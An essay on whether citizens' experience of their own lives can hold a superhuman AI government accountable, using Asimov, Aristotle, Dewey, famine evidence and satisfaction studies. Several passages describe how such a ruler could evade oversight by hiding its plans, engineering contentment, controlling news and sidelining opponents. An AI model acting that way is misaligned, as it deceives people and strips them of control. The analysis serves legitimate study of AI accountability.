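# Whether citizens' experience of their own lives is enough to judge a superhuman government

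## The argument that people can judge a government by how their own lives go

Someone who applies the own-experience test judges a government by whether their own life goes well under it, without assessing its policies or the reasons for them. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who observed in *Politics* that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. Modern voters do something similar when they remove a government because times are hard.

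Judging a government by how one's own life goes would matter most under a ruler whose reasoning nobody could follow. In a superhuman government, which does not exist, an AI far more capable than any citizen or human institution would make the decisions. People usually check a government by listening to its critics or hiring their own experts, but this would help little because no human critic or expert could tell whether the AI's reasons were good. People would still know whether they were hungry or frightened, and the question is whether that knowledge would be enough to judge the government.

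Isaac Asimov imagined such a case in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four computers called the Machines run the world economy. According to Deseret News (2026), they have ended shortages, famine and unemployment. War has stopped as well. Then small things go wrong: a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain falls behind. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks a Machine for the cause, and it answers only that the matter admits of no explanation. He cannot find the cause himself because, according to LitCharts' *I, Robot* study guide, the Machines' work has become far too complex for humans to understand.

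The people hurt by the errors have ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement that wants the Machines gone. Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, guesses that the Machines are easing these opponents out of positions of influence, as gently as they can. A built-in law forbids the Machines to harm human beings, and she thinks they now interpret it as a duty to humanity as a whole, which depends on them. One factory manager loses his plant and finds another job. Byerley thinks this is horrible, Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov ends the story there.

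Nearly everyone alive in that 2052 would say life is good. The Machines therefore pass the own-experience test, probably by a wider margin than any government in history.

### Aristotle's householder and Dewey's shoe

Aristotle was defending a modest share of power for ordinary citizens, the right to elect magistrates and hold them to account. He first gave the opposing argument that only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient properly, and that people who know geometry should choose a geometer. By the same reasoning, only people skilled in government should choose or judge those who govern.

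Aristotle gave three answers. One was that the competent judges of medicine include intelligent laymen who have studied it. Another was that many ordinary people, each with some share of virtue and prudence, may judge better together than a few good men, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner paid for by one person. The third, which takes up a single sentence, was that some arts make things that people without the art can recognise as good or bad. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

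The own-experience test comes from that sentence, but people have since used it to support more than Aristotle claimed. He spoke only of some arts, and he did not argue that ruling is one of them. The same chapter discusses medicine, his opponent's example, where the user's judgment looks less reliable. His three users also differ. The householder has years to find the damp, the guest has an evening, and the pilot is an expert in steering but not in carpentry. Aristotle also thought that each citizen judges imperfectly alone, and that even together they judge well only if they are not "utterly degraded".

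He did not think that a contented majority settles whether a government is just, either. In the chapter before, he denies that the poor act justly when they use their numbers to divide up the property of the rich, and in the chapter after, he identifies the political good with justice, which he equates with the common interest. People can tell from their own lives that they are doing well, but not whether their government wronged others to provide for them.

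Two of the three answers fail for a superhuman government. No layman could study such a ruler's art far enough to judge it as a well-read amateur judges a doctor. Pooling citizens' judgments in an assembly is not enough either, because an assembly is a human institution and the AI is by definition far more capable than any of those. The householder's answer still holds, because the people living in a house can notice a leaking roof just as well however skilled the builder was. This is the best argument for the test, and it is a strong one.

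The American philosopher John Dewey defended this idea in *The public and its problems* (1927) against the journalist Walter Lippmann, who held that modern society had grown too complex for ordinary voters to reach informed judgements and that qualified experts should decide. Dewey agreed that experts may know best how to solve a problem, but he thought they needed citizens to tell them what the problem was. The wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, he wrote, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend it. He also argued that experts who become a separate class lose sight of the needs they are supposed to serve.

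Dewey thought that judging a government took more than noticing when its policies hurt you. He valued voting for the discussion that has to come before it, in which people find out what troubles they share, and he called the improvement of debate and persuasion the problem of the public. He thought ordinary people did not need the skill to carry out investigations, but they did need to be able to judge how investigators' findings bore on their common concerns. He complained that secrecy and propaganda kept the necessary facts from them. He also wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses, watch their effects closely, and revise them accordingly.

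Later readers have noted that the shoe argument proves little by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* describes it, taken in isolation, as an "instrumental and minimal" case for democracy, in which the public's only task is to keep an elite informed. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, points out that it gives administrators a reason to consult the public only if they already want to know what the public needs.

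A superhuman ruler would weaken the argument in another way. Dewey's experts have to ask the wearers where the shoe pinches because they have no other way of finding out. An AI with access to people's medical records, purchases and conversations might find a problem before the people affected noticed it. It would then not need complaints to govern well, and the only reason left to let people complain would be that they can use their complaints against the ruler.

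Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, reads Dewey as measuring policy by the satisfaction that citizens of every sort would still feel after they had lived with it, learned the facts and thought it over, rather than by how pleased people happen to feel. His example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported it by 61% to 31% in 2019. The rational arguments for equality had not changed since at least the 1960s. He argues that opinion changed because people had lived in a society where those rights existed.

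That history is evidence both for and against the own-experience test. Experience taught people something that argument had not, as a defender of the test would predict. Yet the existing law caused discomfort to other people, so most of those who opposed the change in 2004 would have reported none themselves.

### The premises and the four steps

The argument in its strongest form has five premises.

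1. A government is good to the extent that it makes the lives of the people it affects go well.
2. People can tell how well their own lives go, and they need no knowledge of policy to do it.
3. How well people's lives go under a government shows how well that government does its work.
4. The citizens who judge are, between them, all the people whom the government affects.
5. Citizens can keep a government or dismiss it on the basis of that judgement.

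It follows that citizens can hold a government accountable for serving its purpose without understanding its reasons. The premises don't depend on how intelligent the rulers are compared with the ruled, so if the argument works at all, it should also work for an AI government.

Premise 1 is close to Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Sorota opposes the premise in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an essay that starts from Asimov's story, arguing that people want more than comfort. They also want a social order that recognises them as having a voice. On Sorota's view, even an AI that could explain itself perfectly would not give them this, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed".

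A defender can reply that if powerlessness makes people miserable, they will notice, and their misery will count in the test. But a ruler that has to keep people satisfied can do so by hiding from them that they have no say. Calvin says the Machines keep their plans to themselves because the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. If having a say matters even for someone who never misses it, then premise 1 leaves something out, and nobody will discover that from their own experience.

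Premise 5 concerns power, and it can fail while the others hold, because people might judge their ruler with perfect accuracy and still be unable to act on that judgment. In Asimov's story the premise fails completely, since the Machines control the economy and no one can stop them.

The remaining premises concern what citizens would have to know, and they break down into four steps. Premise 2 requires that citizens *notice* how their lives go. Premise 3 requires that they *trace* the part the government caused, since weather, illness, neighbours and luck also affect their lives. It also requires that they *compare*, because a family may be comfortable under a government that passed up the chance of something much better. To do this, they would need some idea of the counterfactual, or what would have happened under a different government or policy. Premise 4 requires that the people who judge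 *cover* everyone affected, but harm to foreigners, or to people not yet born, does not show up in the lives of the citizens who vote.

The argument's biggest problem with a superhuman ruler would be that people judge their lives mainly by comparing them with the past or with a neighboring country. If an AI could have eliminated most disease but only halved it, it would look excellent by either comparison.

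Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the delayed canal in Asimov's story, could take some of these steps but not all of them. He noticed that something had gone wrong because part of the works caved in, and he traced the problem to the Machine, which he said had given him different figures the first time. If Calvin is right, so was he. The regional official discounted his word because Villafranca had attended meetings of the Society for Humanity, and everyone else had a comfortable life and no cause for complaint. Nobody in the story can take the step of comparison. Calvin says that a farming society or a completely urban one might be better for humanity, and that the Machines would steer towards it without telling anyone, since people know only that what they are used to is good.

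### Certifying, exposing and informing

People who appeal to experience may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that experience can certify good government, so that if citizens' lives go well, and keep going well, no further inquiry is necessary. A weaker claim is that experience can expose bad government. Contentment may prove little, but a ruler who does serious harm will hear about it from the people who suffer it. The weakest claim is that experience is useful evidence, to be weighed with whatever else people can find out.

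Real cases support the claim about exposure. Sorota recalls the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities used automated systems to track benefits with minimal human intervention. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the affair helped bring about the Dutch government's resignation in 2021. A family that had not cheated knew the accusation was false without understanding the software, but it could not tell from its own experience that 20,000 others had been accused too. The many households that the systems left alone could not have concluded from their lack of trouble that the systems were sound.

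Which claim is plausible depends a good deal on what sort of thing a government provides. Economists classify goods by how buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them beforehand from *experience goods*, which they can judge only by using them. A tin of tuna is an experience good, and one meal is enough to judge it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence* qualities, which the buyer cannot judge in normal use even afterwards. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased. The patient feels the same afterwards either way.

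Aristotle's house, rudder and feast are experience goods, while his opponent's example, medicine, is largely a credence good. Governments supply both. Anyone can tell whether the bins get emptied or the street is safe to walk down at night, but hardly anyone can tell from daily life whether a banking rule prevented a crash or the army prevented a war. An argument that works for refuse collection may therefore fail for defence, so the question is better asked about each government service than about government as a whole.

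Under a superhuman government, a larger share of what citizens receive would probably be credence goods, whose quality people can't judge even after receiving them. Much of what people hope for from a very capable ruler is foresight, and when foresight succeeds, the problems it prevents never appear. Plato made a related complaint long before economists did, when he imagined a doctor and a pastry cook competing for the approval of children.

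### A worked example with invented numbers

The three claims become easier to tell apart with numbers attached. The ones that follow are invented.

Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that the government is good or bad. Under a good government, a citizen is content with probability 0.9. Under a bad one, the probability is 0.3. Our citizen is content. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the government is good:

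(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%

If the citizen is discontented, the chances of discontent take the place of the chances of contentment, 0.1 under a good government and 0.7 under a bad one:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%

With these numbers, contentment is decent evidence of good government and discontent is stronger evidence of bad government. Contentment raises the belief that the government is good by 25 percentage points, while discontent lowers it by 37.5. Contentment would make good government nearly certain only if bad governments almost never left people content, which means the 0.3 would have to be close to zero. For discontent to do the same for bad government, the 0.1 would have to be close to zero, because good governments would almost never leave people discontented. Experience is useful evidence as long as people are content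 more often under good governments than under bad ones.

Now suppose that a bad government has some way of making people content that works with probability 0.85. Contentment then raises the citizen's belief that the government is good only from 50% to about 51%, and discontent lowers it only to 40%. The citizen's contentment is much weaker evidence than before, even though it feels the same.

Most objections to the own-experience test amount to a claim that one of these probabilities is wrong. Misattribution, which means crediting or blaming a government for something it did not cause, brings the two closer together. If in half of all cases luck alone decides whether a person is content, and the person ends up content in six out of ten of those cases, the chance of contentment drops to 0.75 under a good government and rises to 0.45 under a bad one. Adaptation also narrows the gap. Over the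 years, people get used to hardship, which raises the lower probability, and start taking comforts for granted, which lowers the higher one.

The argument is weaker when the people harmed have no say in the government. If a government is bad solely because of what it does to foreigners, or to people who will live a century from now, its own citizens may be exactly as content as they would be under a good one. If the probability that they are content is 0.9 in both cases, how content they are is no evidence of whether the government is good or bad.

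| Situation | Chance of contentment, good government | Chance of contentment, bad government | Belief that the government is good, if content | Belief that it is good, if discontented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Luck decides half of all cases | 0.75 | 0.45 | 62.5% | about 31% |
| A bad government can produce contentment | 0.9 | 0.85 | about 51% | 40% |
| The harm falls only on outsiders | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

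Aristotle's reply to all this is a good one: ask more people. One contented citizen is weak evidence, but a survey of 1,000 would find about 900 contented under a good government and about 300 under a bad one, a difference too large to mistake. Even totals of 900 and 850 could be told apart in theory, because chance would typically move each by only about ten people.

However, they do so only under two conditions. First, somebody must know in advance what to expect. If a good government might leave anywhere from 80% to 95% of people content, a count of 850 fits a good government as well as a bad one, and there are no past figures for a kind of government nobody has ever lived under. Second, citizens' errors must be independent, so that they cancel out. An economic boom lifts everybody's mood at once, and a single broadcaster may do the same. In the last row of the table, adding respondents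 does not help at all, because the survey covers the wrong people.

The example also treats the figure for bad governments as fixed. That is reasonable for luck and roughly reasonable for adaptation, since neither responds to what a government wants, but not for engineered contentment, the satisfaction that a ruler produces by acting on people's feelings, beliefs or standards instead of improving their lives. A ruler who keeps office by passing the own-experience test has a reason to raise that figure, and the more capable the ruler, the easier it may be to raise it from 0.3 to 0.85.

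## Famine and the press, where experience has worked as a check

The best evidence for the own-experience test comes from famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) claimed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule until 1943, when about 3 million people died in Bengal. After independence in 1947, India gained multiparty elections and a free press, and the great famines stopped, although most Indians remained very poor.

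If Sen is right, Indian voters achieved this without much schooling. As late as 1981, only 26% of Indian women and 55% of Indian men could read (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003, *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*). Few voters could have assessed a policy on grain procurement, but voters knew whether people were starving, and politicians knew voters could tell.

### From hunger to the ballot box

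Sen's explanation starts from the fact that famines are easy to prevent. Most people who die in them are very poor and can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by giving them paid work. India in 1973, and Zimbabwe and Botswana in the early 1980s, had terrible droughts and still fed their people. A government that makes a serious effort will usually succeed, so it mainly needs a reason to try. Sen thought that elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers gave governments that reason.

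Three of the four steps are unusually easy in a famine. People know when they are starving. They can compare their situation with last year, when most of them had food, or with the next province, where people may still be eating. Tracing is also easy, because a farmer who cannot tell a natural drought from a bad irrigation policy can still see whether relief came.

The starving are usually a small part of the electorate, and those who die cannot vote. If citizens voted only on their own lives, a government would have little to fear from a famine, because most voters would have eaten normally throughout it. Sen's mechanism works only if the well-fed learn that others are starving and hold it against the government. They learn this from newspapers, so the famine evidence supports the own-experience test only in combination with a free press.

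### China's false harvests

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Officials pushed peasants into huge communes and moved millions of farm labourers into other work. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*, local officials competed to report wildly exaggerated harvests, out of fear and hope of promotion. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, which often left villagers with nothing. The famine had set in by the spring of 1959, but the leadership began to reverse its policies only in 1961. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to the foundation's own figure of 36 million.

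Sen blamed the delay on China's lack of opposition parties in parliament, a free press and multiparty elections. Without them, for three years nobody forced the government to correct policies that were killing millions a year.

The people who starved knew as well as anyone could what was happening to them, but villagers often believed that only their own district was suffering. Tens of millions of people each had accurate evidence against the government, but they had no way to put it together.

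Mao described a similar problem after the campaign had failed. Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes him as saying, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He was complaining that frightened subordinates had kept the leadership ignorant with their lies, not calling for elections. But many officials knew the truth, and none dared to confront him with it. A free press would have told Mao what was going on and made it harder for him to ignore.

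### Newspapers and relief in sixteen Indian states

India and China differ in so many ways that the contrast between them cannot show how much the press contributed. Comparing India before and after independence helps a little more. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, note that the British administration drew up Famine Codes after 1880. The codes told local officials to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices and respond with public works and relief centres. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Independent India based its relief system on the same codes and did much better. This suggests that officials had long known what to do and had lacked a reason to do it, though much else changed in 1947.

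Besley and Burgess therefore compared India's 16 largest states, using data from 1958 to 1992. They studied how state governments reacted when food production fell or floods destroyed crops, measuring the grain that each state distributed through public shops and the money it spent on disaster relief. Their method accounted for permanent differences between states and for anything that affected all of India in a given year.

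A 1% higher newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more relief spending. States with higher circulation also reacted more strongly when food production fell. After a 10% fall, a state with median circulation distributed 1% more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. Richer states did no more to help than poorer ones. Food distribution was also about 15% higher in election years and the years just before them.

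Their explanation is a model of *retrospective voting*, which means voting on how things have gone under the present government, not on its promises. In this model, poor citizens hit by a drought can see for themselves whether help arrives. Poor citizens who escaped it learn this from the press. They don't need to be altruistic to care, because the government's response is evidence of how it would treat them if they were hit next time.

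Besley and Burgess found that higher circulation of regional-language newspapers was associated with more relief, while circulation in English and Hindi made no difference. Regional papers are more likely to report a local crop failure, and the people who need relief are more likely to read them. The difference between the papers is a good reason to doubt that the association merely reflects something else, such as education, which makes people better at demanding help. A general effect of education ought to have shown up in all three groups.

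They also tested the link between circulation and relief using only the differences in circulation that party ownership of newspapers could predict. Circulation tended to be lower where political parties owned more of the newspapers, and the link became stronger in this test. The test is weaker than the one on language because it assumes that ownership affects relief only through circulation, and a state where parties own the newspapers may well run its relief differently for other reasons.

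The study is also limited because it measures relief rather than lives saved. By its basic estimate, a state distributed only about 27 grams more grain per person for every kilogram per person lost from the harvest. That may have been enough if the grain went to those who would otherwise have starved, but the figures don't show whether it was.

### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

Sen claims that famines don't happen in democracies with a free press, so a dictatorship that avoids famine doesn't contradict him. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) mentions Kenya, which had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. Only a famine in a democracy would count against Sen, and his critics have proposed several examples.

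The first case is the Indian state of Bihar, where a severe drought struck in 1966 and nine of the 17 districts produced less than half their normal output. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports one survey in which average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. The registered death rate in 1967 was 34% higher than in 1968. The government declared a famine in April 1967, and many authors have since praised its relief effort. Jean Drèze, an economist who has written several books with Sen, found "precious little evidence" for the praise. Myhrvold-Hanssen concludes that Bihar had a famine as Sen describes one, though Sen never formally defined the term.

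The missing definition matters because Sen's claim depends heavily on the word "substantial". Sen counted the 1973 drought in Maharashtra, India, as a famine averted, while the World Peace Foundation counts it as a famine.

Malawi is a harder case for him. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a country with competitive elections, a 94% turnout in 1999 and a press that was freer than most in southern Africa. Floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by about 30%, and by 2002 people were eating sawdust and wild roots. Estimates of deaths range from a few hundred to 85,000, but Rubin thinks at least thousands died. The government acknowledged the problem and asked foreign donors for food in August 2001, and a former deputy agriculture minister voiced concern that voters would punish a poor response in the 2004 election.

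The voters' threat was real, but it did not prevent the famine. Rubin argues that the government lacked the means to act. Lenders had advised it to reduce its grain reserve from 175,000 tons to about 60,000. Officials disposed of the whole reserve, much of it in dubious sales, and donors then held back aid until they found out what had happened to the grain. In 1992, under a dictator, Malawi had lost about 60% of its maize harvest but avoided famine because donors sent 234,000 tons of cereals, compared with 48,000 in 2002. Some of the people who could have prevented the 2002 famine were foreign officials, whom Malawians could not vote out.

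Malawi had a free press, but its Ministry of Agriculture also greatly overstated the harvest of cassava, a root crop it had been urging farmers to grow. The American famine-warning service accepted the figures and forecast a food surplus in January 2002. Yet cassava prices were rising almost in step with maize prices, so anyone who shopped at a market could have known that cassava was scarce too.

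Rubin, in *The Niger Famine*, also classes Niger's 2005 food crisis as a famine. Prices, rather than a collapse in food production, put food out of reach. Niger's president denied at the time that there was a famine, telling reporters that his people looked well-fed.

Sen's defenders have replied that these democracies were not working properly. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* blames Malawi's famine on officials who hoarded grain until ordinary people could not afford it. This reply has some merit, but it can make Sen's thesis circular. If any famine is enough to show that a democracy was not working, no famine could refute the thesis.

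A better reply is that the exceptions are mostly small. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the famine researcher Alex de Waal plotted famines against a freedom-of-expression score from 0 to 1. Among the countries he compared, all but one of the famines at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people.

The exception was southern Sudan in the late 1980s, when the country had an elected parliament and a fairly free press. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in that parliament and that the newspapers largely ignored them. This fits the theory in Plümper and Neumayer's *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (2009). Relief means higher taxes or food prices for people who are not hungry, so even an elected government may find it politically rational to do nothing. They expect famine deaths to be possible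 in democracies but likely lower than in autocracies. De Waal argued in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000) that democratic institutions prevent famine only if people build political coalitions that use them to do so.

### Famines since 2024

Monitors detected famine in several parts of Sudan in 2024, and the *2025 Global Hunger Index* described famine as under way in Gaza in September 2025. Sudan fits Sen's claim easily, since it is at war and has no elected government. The country is still in danger, with nearly 19.5 million people facing acute food insecurity in May, 135,000 of them in the most severe category, according to the Associated Press report *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026).

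Gaza is a harder case for Sen's thesis, because Israel, which controls most of what enters the territory, has elections and opposition newspapers. Its government rejected the finding of famine. De Waal counts Gaza among the famines that strike a targeted minority, along with those in Tigray in Ethiopia and north-eastern Nigeria. Sen would probably not call it a counterexample. He classed the famines in Ireland and India under British rule as cases of "alien rule", although Britain itself had a parliament and a lively press, and the people of Gaza do not vote in Israeli elections. Sen's thesis survives on this reading, but a democracy may then protect only its own voters from famine.

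With the recent cases added, de Waal still found that very few famines strike countries with more freedom of expression than their regional average. Almost all the exceptions were in collapsed or incapable states, or hit a targeted group. He considers Sen's hypothesis confirmed, but his graphs don't separate the effect of censorship from that of war, which can cause both censorship and famine. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* (2026) estimates that about one in ten ongoing wars causes a great famine.

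The information this mechanism depends on has become scarcer. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) warns that monitoring is weakening in many of the countries at greatest risk of hunger.

### Hunger that never makes the news

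Drèze and Sen themselves pointed out the most serious limit of India's success. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), they compared ordinary death rates in India and China in the 1980s. At China's death rate, nearly 4 million fewer Indians would have died each year. About every eight years, these extra deaths added up to more than China had lost in its great famine. They came from disease and poor health care as well as undernutrition, and they happened under a free press and regular elections.

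Indian voters prevented famine but put up with chronic hunger, which was the larger disaster. Part of the reason is that chronic hunger is not news. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites a malnutrition rate of 53% among Indian children under five, and a rate like that hardly changes from one month to the next. Chronic hunger also doesn't stand out to a labourer who has been underfed every year and has no good year to compare with this one. Sen has observed something similar about people in poor health who report little illness. Finally, the remedies for chronic hunger, such as schools, clinics and land reform, take longer than famine relief and may not show results before the next election.

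Besley and Burgess found the same divide. Both of their measures of relief responded to shocks, but neither was related to a state's level of poverty.

The southern state of Kerala did much better. In 1981 women's life expectancy there was 67.6 years, compared with 52.1 in India as a whole, although Kerala was one of the poorer states. It also had by far the highest newspaper circulation of the 16 states. Myhrvold-Hanssen gives most of the credit to land reform and education, while Sen stresses public discussion, which he thinks people need in order to understand their own needs. If Sen is right, chronic deprivation can become a political issue, but only after people have argued about it and learned that others live better.

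### A ruler in control of food and news

Some of what made famine easy to judge would remain under a superhuman government. Such a government might influence people's feelings about many things, but it would have great difficulty persuading starving families that they had eaten. Discontent over a famine also comes close to proving bad government, because a competent ruler who cares about the victims almost never lets a famine happen.

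An AI that measured harvests and prices for itself would not have believed China's reports or Malawi's cassava figures. This would be a gain, since some of the worst famines grew out of errors that nobody corrected. Any famine that still occurred would also be stronger evidence against the ruler, which could hardly claim ignorance.

Citizens could more easily assign blame for a famine if a single ruler supplied all their food. Malawians could reasonably blame the floods, the officials who sold the grain, the lenders or the donors. But if the ruler also controlled the news, it could blame the shortage on crop disease or sabotage, and no independent reporter would be able to check. It could also tell each district that its shortage was purely local, as Chinese villagers believed under a human government.

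A ruler that needed public approval would have good reason to prevent famine, so the absence of famine would be weak evidence of how it behaved otherwise. It could spread a shortage so thinly that nobody starved but millions of children grew up underfed, which Indian governments got away with even under a free press. It could also let the harm fall on a group that other citizens rarely heard about, as happened in Sudan in the 1980s, when Sudanese newspapers largely ignored the south.

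Even perfect reporting would be useless if citizens could not remove the ruler. Indian state governments responded to newspapers because they faced elections. Malawi's donors held much of the food but faced no elections, and a superhuman government that could not be voted out would permanently be in the same position. For famine to remain a check on a superhuman government, reporters and elections would both have to stay outside its control.

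## Patients, students and clinic users who rate people who know more than they do

Hunger is unusually easy to judge, but much of what a government provides is more like medicine or teaching, where people feel some of the results and miss others. Patients and students cannot follow most of their doctor's or professor's reasoning, yet American health plans and universities use their ratings to help decide pay and promotion. These ratings are the nearest everyday parallel to citizens judging a far more capable ruler, and researchers can check them against other measures, such as deaths or later exam results.

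### Satisfied patients and their death rates

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues studied 51,946 American adults who took part in a national health survey between 2000 and 2007. Participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for differences in age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care.

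In the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. They were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 people over an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The death rate was 26% higher among the most satisfied, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

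Fenton and his colleagues suspected that unnecessary treatment was the cause. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, and they give better ratings to doctors who agree. Some of that treatment does harm. If this explanation is right, patients were giving doctors better ratings for treatment that shortened their lives.

An obvious alternative explanation is that very sick people depend on their doctors more and rate them more warmly. When the researchers left out the patients in the worst health, the difference in death rates grew to 44%. Critics were still not convinced. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* used the same survey but separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. Satisfied patients had a higher rate of unpreventable deaths, but satisfaction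 had no clear link with preventable ones. That suggests the satisfied patients differed from the rest in ways that had little to do with their doctors. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale from one survey to the next, so a single answer is a poor measure of how satisfied someone was over several years.

In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, the original team later repeated the work with 92,952 people, counting deaths within two years. They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income. When they also adjusted for health, the death rate among the most satisfied was 57% higher than among the least satisfied. The link held for women but not for men.

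The finding therefore depends on how researchers measure health, and the 2012 study measured it largely by asking the patients. A cheerful person may overrate both their doctor and their own health. Among people who report equal health, the cheerful ones would then be sicker, and they would die more often whatever their doctors did. This is only a possibility, and it doesn't explain why women differed from men.

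The most satisfied patients did not live longer than others, although they should have if patients could recognise the care that keeps them alive. This evidence does not show that satisfying patients causes their deaths.

### Safety in hospitals

Other research gives more support to patients' judgment. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) systematically reviewed 55 studies and found that better reported experience usually went with better health, safer care, taking medicines as prescribed and attending screening. Some of these links probably arise because patients follow the advice of doctors they trust. In that case good manners are part of good treatment, and patients are right to value them. The review found less evidence that patients' reports matched the technical quality of their care.

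A newer review of 30 studies, nearly all of hospital patients, reached a more cautious conclusion (King, Ainley and colleagues, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, 2026). Seven studies found a consistent link between better experience and safer care, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial. The reviewers work for a charity that sells patient surveys, so they have an interest in finding surveys informative, though their mixed verdict does not seem to reflect it.

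Patients judged care most accurately when something had gone wrong that they could feel. People who had complications after hip, knee or hernia operations reported worse care, and so did hospital patients who had at least one adverse event. In one study, satisfaction with pain control and with getting help correlated with the rate of safety problems, but satisfaction with explanations of medicines did not. In another, patients' overall satisfaction correlated with their own sense of safety but not with the staff's view of the hospital's safety culture.

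King and colleagues suggest in their review that specific questions may detect harm better than a single overall rating. All six studies that found no link had asked only about overall experience. But so had five of the seven studies that found a consistent link, and a study that asks about many things has more chances to find at least one link. The suggestion is plausible, but the review provides little evidence for it.

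Patient ratings seem to reflect the quality of care better when compared between whole hospitals than between individual patients. Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a Harvard study in which hospitals with higher patient ratings had lower death and readmission rates. A hospital's average score combines the answers of cheerful and gloomy patients, so differences in temperament largely cancel out. This is Aristotle's point about pooling many imperfect judges. But the patients may not have detected good surgery, since a well-run hospital may do well at both surgery and courtesy.

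Patients can also report things that nobody else can. Ron Hays, a survey researcher, pointed out that only patients know whether an explanation made sense to them. He was answering the view that patients lack the expertise to judge the quality of care. A surgeon who can check another surgeon's stitches still has to ask the patient whether they understood what to do at home.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

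Students usually choose their courses and professors, which makes it hard to tell good teaching from good students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Their data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007.

Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus. All its professors used the same syllabus and gave the same exams, and each professor marked the same question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour his own class. All students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering. They could therefore measure how much each calculus professor raised students' marks in calculus and in the later courses that built on it.

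Professors who ranked high on their students' calculus marks tended to rank low on those students' marks in later courses. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and -1 means exactly opposite ones. Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with results in calculus and -0.31 with results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth for student ratings.

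Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in calculus but better in later courses. Carrell and West could only guess why. The professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while the more experienced ones taught the subject more broadly.

The effects on marks were small. Replacing an average professor with one who was better by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses. The study also covered only one subject at one military college. But on all six questions that Carrell and West reported, professors whose students did better in later courses tended to get lower ratings.

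The students had some basis for their ratings, since they gave higher ones to professors who helped them do well in the course they were taking, which they were in a good position to notice. They could not see how well it would prepare them for a course they had not yet taken. Even afterwards, a student struggling with aeronautical engineering could not know whether his calculus professor was the cause, or how a different one would have prepared him. Carrell and West could trace later results to professors and compare those professors only because they had records for thousands of students whom the registrar had assigned at random.

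In the invented example earlier in this report, contentment was either evidence of good government or no evidence at all. But at the Air Force Academy, a high rating was weak evidence that a professor was worse at preparing students for later courses.

### Feeling that one has learned

Students can also misjudge a class that has only just ended. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly split 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard into two groups for two classes. In each class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the example problems, while the other first tried to solve the problems in small groups and then saw the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, and both received identical handouts.

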